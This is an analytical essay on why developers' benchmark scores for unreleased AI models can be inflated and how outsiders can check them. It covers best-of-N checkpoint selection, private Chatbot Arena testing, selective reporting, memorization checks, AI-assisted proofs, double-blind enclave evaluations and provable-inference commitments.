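| Equally good checkpoints | Standard deviations above the true score | Inflation with 2 points of noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best of several independent scores is too high on average whenever scores vary by chance, whether or not they follow a bell curve. If F(x) is the chance that one score is no higher than x, the chance that all N scores are no higher than x is F(x)^N. That is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the best score is more likely than a single score to exceed x.

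In practice the inflation is usually smaller than in the table, because a developer's checkpoints all answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to include many questions on a topic that all the checkpoints handle well, their scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't add to the inflation from picking the highest score. If r is the correlation between the checkpoints' errors, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the inflation for ten checkpoints falls from 3.1 points to about 1.5.

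Some of the winner's lead may also be real. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck independently varies by the same amount. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the best one should be about 4.4 points above the average, with half of that lead coming from ability and half from luck.

In a fresh test, this checkpoint would score about 2.2 points lower on average, even though it hadn't become worse. The developer chose it partly because it got lucky, and that luck wouldn't carry over. Rerunning the same questions removes only the luck that varies from run to run. If some questions happened to suit the checkpoint, only a test with new questions will reveal it.

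This kind of selection can't explain the 15-point gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores. With a standard error of 3.2 points, OpenAI would have had to choose from hundreds of thousands of equally good checkpoints to gain that much by luck alone.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The main measurement of this effect comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, turns these contests into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names and then decide which one to release.

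Singh and colleagues studied 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million contests. The public records left out the private entries, so the researchers collected another 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models for their identities. Responses from models with code names such as "kronus" and "polus" identified them as Llama, trained by Meta.

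In this way the researchers found 27 private Meta variants shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 if a separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included. The true totals could be higher, because the researchers couldn't identify the makers of 14 other models, or lower, because two code names can belong to the same model, as they did in one of the researchers' own experiments.

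One successor to the variants then appeared publicly in second place, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Meta had tuned this version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation, and it differed slightly from the one available to users. A high rating could therefore mislead users even if luck had not raised it.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of private testing with a simulation and two real experiments. LMArena published its own estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

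| Source | What it compared | Difference in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | Best of 20 variants against a single entry | about 50 points |
| Singh and colleagues, experiment | Two identical copies of one model (1069 and 1052) | 17 points |
| Singh and colleagues, experiment | Two variants of another model (1097 and 1059) | 38 points |
| LMArena, own analysis | Best of 50 tests, with 3,000 votes | about 11 points |

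A summary box in the paper also gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, whereas the main text gives 50 points from 20. LMArena correctly objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, which determined the result. The gain in the box implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the gain in the main text implies about 27. We can't infer Meta's actual gain from either figure, because its variants may have been much more or less alike.

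The two sides were also measuring different things. The simulated variants differed in real strength, so some of the 50 points came from finding a model that was better by Arena voters' standards. LMArena's 11 points seem to come from luck alone, since LMArena said the effect would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good entries would be rated about 14 points too high.

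LMArena correctly attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that is allowed to publish the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise. The gap here was large enough that four other models ranked between the two copies.

Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. LMArena replied that any developer could test privately, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The Decoder reported that LMArena also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant people like best.

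Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants a developer could test at once, for example at three. LMArena's preliminary plans included neither change. Instead, it promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would label a model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

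New votes reduce the inflation. If a model had 3,000 votes when its developer chose it and then gets another 3,000, the part of its rating that came from luck falls by roughly half. But this works only if people keep voting on the same model. A score in a launch announcement includes no later votes, and outsiders can't rerun a preview version that the developer keeps private.

### Missing benchmarks and chosen rivals

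Developers report scores on only a small share of the available benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, compiled 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover 10.3% of the possible combinations, an average of about 15 benchmarks per configuration. By contrast, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had scores for 64.2% of the possible combinations of its 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks.

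Many of the gaps must be innocent. Some models are older than the benchmarks, and few developers would test a general chatbot on every specialist subject. A developer may also drop a benchmark because it has become too easy. In September 2024, OpenAI said that leading models did so well on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that the results no longer distinguished the models. Its table of o1 results still included MATH but not GSM8K. Readers can check such an explanation against other models' scores.

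Usually, though, the developer gives no explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no GPQA Diamond scores for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, although developers elsewhere had reported them for models of similar size. Outsiders couldn't tell from the public record whether the Indian developers had skipped the test or withheld the result.

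One partial remedy is to give more weight to benchmarks that competing developers also report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the headline results of five models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept only the benchmarks used in at least two of the five reports. This filters out tests that a single developer picked because they suited its model, but it can't reveal a test that every developer left out because all the models did badly.

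Selective omission should make models look stronger on the benchmarks that developers report than on the ones they don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the statistical method behind the ECI, tested this. It estimated models' capabilities twice, first from nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score, then from ten on which none had. The difference between the two sets of estimates was not statistically significant.

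That is reassuring about the popular benchmarks as a group, but the test would miss a common omission. If a developer hides one weak model's score on a popular benchmark, the benchmark still counts as reported because someone has published a score on it.

Readers can more easily spot when a lab leaves out rival models. In the slides that Willison transcribed from the o3 livestream, the charts for AIME, GPQA Diamond and Codeforces showed only OpenAI's models. Viewers could see how much o3 improved on OpenAI's earlier models, but not whether it was ahead of competitors.

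When developers do include rival models, they often copy those models' scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers copied some or all of the comparison scores in 22 of the reports and reran the rival models in a common setup in only eight. Copied scores can come from tests run under quite different conditions, as in Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4.

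Rerunning rival models only partly solves the problem, because a developer knows how to get the best out of its own model and has little reason to take the same trouble over a rival's. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists such reruns among the pitfalls of model comparisons, along with handpicked competitors and benchmarks.

### Developers' scores against independent ones

Independent tests could show whether developers' scores are generally too high, but there are few to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

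The researchers could compare several organizations' scores for the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Among the broader set of all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% showed such differences. Neither figure measures how often scores were exaggerated, because the threshold doesn't account for chance variation and testers may have used different settings.

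Readers often can't find out what those settings were. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, and checked for basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the token limit. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

Results that came only from developers were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Independent tests are scarce on agentic benchmarks, though they would be especially useful there because the scaffold can greatly affect the score.

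The evidence on whether developers report higher scores than outside testers is mixed. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on certain benchmarks than the models' developers did. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA agreed with the developers' scores, but its FrontierMath result for o3 was far below OpenAI's. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract a fixed number of points from every developer's score.

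### A result that held up

OpenAI's o1 did about as well after release as its September 2024 scores had suggested. On December 17, OpenAI (2024) released a version of o1 to developers and published new scores. The percentages below are for single attempts.

| Benchmark | o1-preview, September | o1, before release | o1, released version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% |
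| MATH | 85.5% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 1,891 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | not given | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | not given | 73.9% | 71.0% |

The released version did better on three of these tests and slightly worse on the other three. The drop on GPQA Diamond is well within the standard error of about 3 points. Some of the gain on the AIME may also be luck, because OpenAI's figure for o1-preview changed from 44.6% in September to 42.0% in December. The Codeforces rating of 1,891 comes from a slide in the o3 livestream, and OpenAI may have measured it differently from the earlier rating.

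MMLU is missing from the table because OpenAI apparently swapped two numbers. In September it listed 92.3% for o1-preview and 90.8% for o1, but in December it gave o1-preview 90.8%. If the September numbers were swapped, o1's score fell from 92.3% before release to 91.8% after.

OpenAI trained the model further between the two sets of scores, so they come from different checkpoints. The released version also used 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview on average, so OpenAI is unlikely to have kept the scores up simply by letting the model reason for longer.

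In the system card, o1 scored 40.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, slightly below o1-preview's 41.3%. The version released on December 17 scored 48.9%, but OpenAI didn't say whether it had changed the scaffold as well as the model.

All these scores come from OpenAI, so they show that its claims were consistent but don't independently confirm them. They can be compared only because OpenAI published single-attempt scores both times. A reader who remembered o1's 83.3% on the AIME, scored by majority vote of 64 answers, would have thought the released version's 79.2% was a decline.

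## What have developers shown of their unreleased models in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic published a long testing report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organizations. Nine weeks later, it began selling the public a model that was about as good on most of the tests given to both. OpenAI and Anthropic also used AI to solve open mathematics problems and published the proofs. Outsiders can trust a checked proof more than a score, but a proof doesn't show how often the model fails.

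### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, 2026, and the company published its scores on April 7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which would help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, in a program called Project Glasswing. The company had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

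The table gives some of the April scores, in percent. The third column shows the better score of two rival public models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 (public) | Best rival | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 80.6 | 93.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 57.7 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0 | 44.4 | 56.8 |
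| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7 | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| USAMO 2026 (US mathematical olympiad) | 42.3 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

Mythos Preview's lead over the best public model ranged from 20 points on SWE-bench Pro to 0.2 on GPQA Diamond, which is about half a question out of 198. Rivals' scores matter because a gain over a developer's own earlier model can overstate the lead over public models. Mythos Preview scored 55 points higher than Anthropic's earlier model in the olympiad row, but only 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4, which anyone could already use.

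Anthropic disclosed far more about its test conditions for Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for o3 on FrontierMath. Most of the scores are averages over five trials of the final checkpoint at maximum reasoning effort, not the best of several runs. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic also gave the token budget (1 million per task) and a second score from a rerun with a corrected set of tasks and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the usual one. It reran the test because the standard time limits cut off some slow but successful work. The model's score rose from 82% to 92.1%.

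Anthropic also checked for memorized answers and found some signs of them. SWE-bench problems come from public code, and one of Mythos Preview's patches reproduced the exact helper functions of the official solution. Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each patch was to be memorized, then removed the suspicious problems, which made up 8–15% of each of three SWE-bench tests. This reduced Mythos Preview's leads over Opus 4.6, which had been between 9.5 and 24 points, by at most 3.5 points. Memorization can therefore explain only a small part of those leads, unless the Claude model missed many memorized patches.

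The check on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, was more convincing. Most of its questions and answers were in the training data, so Anthropic rewrote 100 of them to change the right answers. Mythos Preview did better on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic couldn't write enough equivalent questions for MMMU-Pro, another test of questions with images, so it left out the score and explained why. Readers can't verify that explanation, but it gives them a reason for the omission other than a bad result.

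### METR's estimate

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length.

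The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 runs on long tasks, but these are less informative than runs on 30 different tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The estimate for Mythos Preview could therefore shift a lot if the model happened to be good at one or two of the five long tasks. METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours on this task set are unreliable.

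The result is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's public model, Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, well inside the interval for Mythos Preview. METR gave both models largely the same tasks, so the difference between them may be more certain than the interval suggests. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence for comparing the two models.

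Forecasting AI Futures extrapolated a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, far above the top of METR's interval. It cited Anthropic's own tests, in which the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to settle this, and I would trust METR's less precise estimate over the 87-hour figure.

By November, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

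### What the public got in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that the two share the same underlying model, but that Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems screen its conversations and pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic later suspended access to both, then restored it.

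Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the release came, since Anthropic had recently thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. The table compares percentage scores from Anthropic's two system cards.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 95.5 | 95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 80.3 | 80 |
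| SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.0 | 54.9 | not given |
| OSWorld | 79.6 in April, 85.4 when rerun | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 59.0 | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 64.5 | not given |
| BioMysteryBench, hard problems | 29.6 | 46.1 | not given |

The public version of o3 scored far below the preview version on ARC-AGI. By contrast, Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, slightly beat the restricted Mythos Preview on the two programming tests for which Anthropic gave both models' scores. But Fable 5 was a newer model, so this doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview.

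An unreleased model's matching lag can be much longer for one ability than for another. On SWE-bench Pro, the lag was nine weeks. The next-best public model in Anthropic's June comparison was Opus 4.8, with 69.2%. Fable 5 didn't end the lag for hacking, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, because its safeguards kept it from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's tests.

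The safeguards also affect ordinary scores. They triggered in fewer than 5% of user sessions on average, but in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Opus 4.8 then finished those runs. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on this test and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Because Fable 5's score includes the runs Opus 4.8 finished, it is a better measure of what customers get than of the underlying model.

In the OSWorld row, Anthropic corrected Mythos Preview's score upward. It fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen, raised the limit on tokens per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 and reran the test, and the score rose by almost six points from April's 79.6%. Fable 5's 85.0% is well above the April score but shows no progress over the rerun. Pre-release scores can be too low as well as too high, and the public couldn't tell that this one was too low because it couldn't run the model.

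### The unit distance problem

Mathematical proofs don't have this drawback, since people can check them without access to the model. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points on a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does better, with this many pairs, where C is a constant:

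n^(1 + C/log log n)

As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10^21, but it disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

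Erdős's grid can be described using numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. It then used established results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of them noted that a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer mathematically, because it would probably have needed entirely new ideas. The model instead applied known tools in a new place. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that it "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto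 thought AI's advantage was partly that it can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed.

OpenAI said that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many. One success would be impressive out of ten problems, but out of a thousand it could mean that the model fails almost every time. The company's chart of success against computing used covered only the unit distance problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it. The success rate on the rest of the collection was presumably much lower.

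### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that most of them came with only one prompt.

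The success rate is therefore about 9% (372 of 4,000). Because 4,000 is a round number, the true rate could be about a percentage point higher or lower. The rate also includes problems on which the model made progress without solving them, so the share it fully solved must be smaller.

The total lets a mathematician roughly estimate the odds that the model would help with a similar problem. Hundreds of new results alone could mean that the model solves most open problems or hardly any. The estimate depends on how OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems, because a list with many neglected, easier questions would give a higher solve rate than a list of famous ones.

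Counting the failed attempts also raises the apparent time per result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking for most results. If the failed attempts took equally long, the whole project took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 372 successes. That is still a short time for new mathematics, but it's about ten times OpenAI's figure.

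About 45% of OpenAI's 722 AI math manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves roughly 400 without it. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI cautioned readers about possible mistakes in results without such code.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on the same construction. At least 0.4% of the manuscripts were therefore flawed, and the true share could be higher because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers in a day. Since one mistake can invalidate several manuscripts, the 372 groups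 are a better count of separate pieces of evidence than the 722 manuscripts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came from Anthropic. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

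The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, but a computer checks each step. People only needed to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions, along with a proof of a broader statement about related functions.

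The result is less clear as evidence of what the model can do alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As Tao's imaginary olympiad team illustrates, an expert who steers a model away from dead ends may supply much of what makes a proof possible. By contrast, Anthropic said an internal model needed no human input to find the core algorithm for its October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis.

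Still, generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis without such a model, so Claude must have contributed something that expert guidance alone could not. No one knows how much of the proof it could have found with a different mathematician, or with none.

### Proofs compared with scores

A Lean-checked proof of an open problem avoids the main doubts about o3's FrontierMath score, since nobody can have had the answer beforehand unless a solution went unnoticed in an old paper. Unlike with OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad proofs, it also doesn't matter who does the grading, because Lean either accepts or rejects a proof and skeptics can run the check themselves.

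Undisclosed computing also matters less for a proof than for a benchmark score. If a developer makes 10,000 attempts at a proof and publishes the one that works, the theorem is still true, but a benchmark score selected that way would mislead readers about the model.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but outsiders must rely on the developer to know whether a model wrote it, how many prompts it took and how much people helped. They also can't use the proof to check OpenAI's statement that its unit distance model had no special training in mathematics.

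Benchmark scores measure reliability better than solutions to open problems do. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so every failure lowers the score, whereas readers don't learn about failures on open problems unless the developer reports how many the model attempted. Scores also let readers compare models. The unit distance and Riemann proofs don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the better model, because the problems and the human help were different.

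Proving theorems is weak evidence that a model can do work outside mathematics, where there is often no quick way to check an answer. Newsroom America describes two tests from METR's November update that depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These were public models, and an unreleased one might do better. But reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics, works best when a computer can check the answer, so a model that proves famous theorems could still be poor at choosing which research is worth doing.

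## Who can check a result from a model the public cannot use?

Before release, only testers chosen by the developer can run the model. Everyone else has to check what the developer publishes, such as a proof, or wait for the release. No single check catches everything that can go wrong. The strongest evidence would come from an outside tester using questions the developer has never seen, with a record of which model was tested. In 2026, Google and Anthropic each tried technology that could help with this, but both trials used models already public.

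### What each check rules out

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own report | Quiet changes to the claim later, since the figures are on record | Runs and benchmarks the developer left out |
| Outside graders chosen by the developer | Wrong answers marked as right | Attempts the developer discarded before grading |
| Benchmark owner runs the test | A misreported score | Training on the benchmark's questions |
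| Held-out set | Memorized answers | A computing budget that customers will never get |
| Evaluator with early access | Reliance on tests the developer picked | A different checkpoint at release |
| Retest after release | A product that falls short of the announced score | Whether the preview version really reached that score |

Outside grading is the easiest of these checks to overrate. Even the official Olympiad coordinators who marked Google's proofs in 2025 could confirm only that the proofs were correct, not how the model had produced them. ARC Prize had more control because it ran its test of o3 itself, so there is little reason to doubt the 75.7% score. But it had no control over what OpenAI released, and the model released four months later was different from the one it had tested.

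A retest after release gives customers the most useful number, but it can't settle a dispute about the preview version, such as the one over o3's 25% score on FrontierMath.

### Keeping the questions secret

A held-out set is hard to keep secret once testing begins. When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question in plain text. Developers can promise not to store the questions, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts and promises can't rule out an accidental leak into later training. It cites a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models examined.

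In October 2026, one model fell in the rankings as a benchmark index switched to more private questions. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth out of 215 models, with 55 points on version 4 of the Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, and Kimi dropped to ninth. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that about 60% of the new index uses private questions or held-out answers.

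Artificial Analysis had changed the index for every model, not just Kimi. It called version 5 its biggest upgrade since January. Pearl thought the change was meant to curb "benchmaxxing", the practice of preparing models for tests with old questions available online.

The drop doesn't prove that Moonshot did this. The physicist Stephen Hsu thought US models were better at mathematics and science, which he said Chinese laboratories had not made a priority. If he is right, a new mix of subjects could have lowered Kimi's rank even if Kimi had not been trained on any of the old questions. Separate scores on the public and private questions, for Kimi and its rivals, would help show which explanation is right.

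People outside Moonshot could use Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) were published. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes using it through Moonshot's paid service on launch day, when Moonshot didn't plan to publish the weights until November 4.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a better example of an outside check on a pre-release result. Artificial Analysis had already evaluated the model when Google announced it on October 28, before its release, and it ranked first on the new index with 59 points. This score is more credible than one from Google alone because an independent firm ran the tests and many of the questions or answers were private, though the model customers get may still differ from the one tested.

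### The double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to evaluate a model while keeping both the questions and the model secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that usually either the evaluator has to hand over its questions or the developer has to hand over its model's weights, but neither had to in the pilot.

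The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on sale. Two organizations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

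Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps, one of them optional:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and testing code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
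3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each party can compare it with the expected fingerprint before sending anything secret.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to work with.
5. Each party uploads its secret material and code. It can black out parts of the code, but those parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
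6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves the test.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The developer hides its weights and some of its code, while the evaluator hides its prompts and, if it wishes, some of its method. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software for exchanging and approving the code, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

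The enclave is meant to guarantee that nobody outside can read the data and that the agreed program runs unaltered. The cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break these guarantees deliberately. A flaw in the software or a leaked hardware key could also break them.

The pilot mainly showed that the method works with a commercial model and a private benchmark. Trask and colleagues reported no scores for Gemini, so outsiders learned nothing new about the model's abilities. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, and the legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle.

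The pilot fell short of the full procedure because Gemini runs on proprietary Google code, and replacing all of it with open code would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect everything or confirm that every hidden part used only approved functions. It accepted the setup knowing this, but its confidence that no code copied the prompts rested partly on trust in Google.

Google made the model, owned the cloud service and provided the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An evaluator would have a stronger guarantee if the enclave ran at a cloud company with no stake in the result and an independent party verified the report. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, but testing the largest models would require linking many chips securely.

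For pre-release results, the evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model the weights belong to, because it can't see them. The developer could submit one checkpoint for testing and sell another.

### Proof of which model answered

In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype that could help close this gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that answers alone don't reliably show which model wrote them. For example, a company that resells access to a model could secretly switch to a cheaper one, and the answers might still look good.

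The prototype, FlashProve, makes a developer commit to a particular model in advance. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the developer first spends about 39 minutes turning the weights into a commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file that ties the developer to those exact weights. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each answer, the developer then computes a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, which is "zero-knowledge", meaning that it doesn't reveal the secret weights.

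A developer could publish such a commitment alongside a pre-release score. If it later sold the same model, it could use the commitment to prove that to customers and evaluators, but it couldn't produce a valid proof if it had changed the weights. If OpenAI had done this for o3, outsiders wouldn't have had to wait for the company to confirm that the released model was different.

The main obstacle is the computing required. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

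Proofs that take this much computation are impractical for every answer to every customer, but feasible for a benchmark run. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. If o3's answers were as easy to prove as Maverick's, and the speed held for long answers, one H100 would take about three and a half days to prove the 33.5 million tokens of o3's cheaper semi-private ARC-AGI run. The 5.7 billion tokens of the expensive run would take about 600 days, or six days on 100 chips.

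Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

The software also needs checking. Anthropic used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but it doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so people have to compare them by hand.

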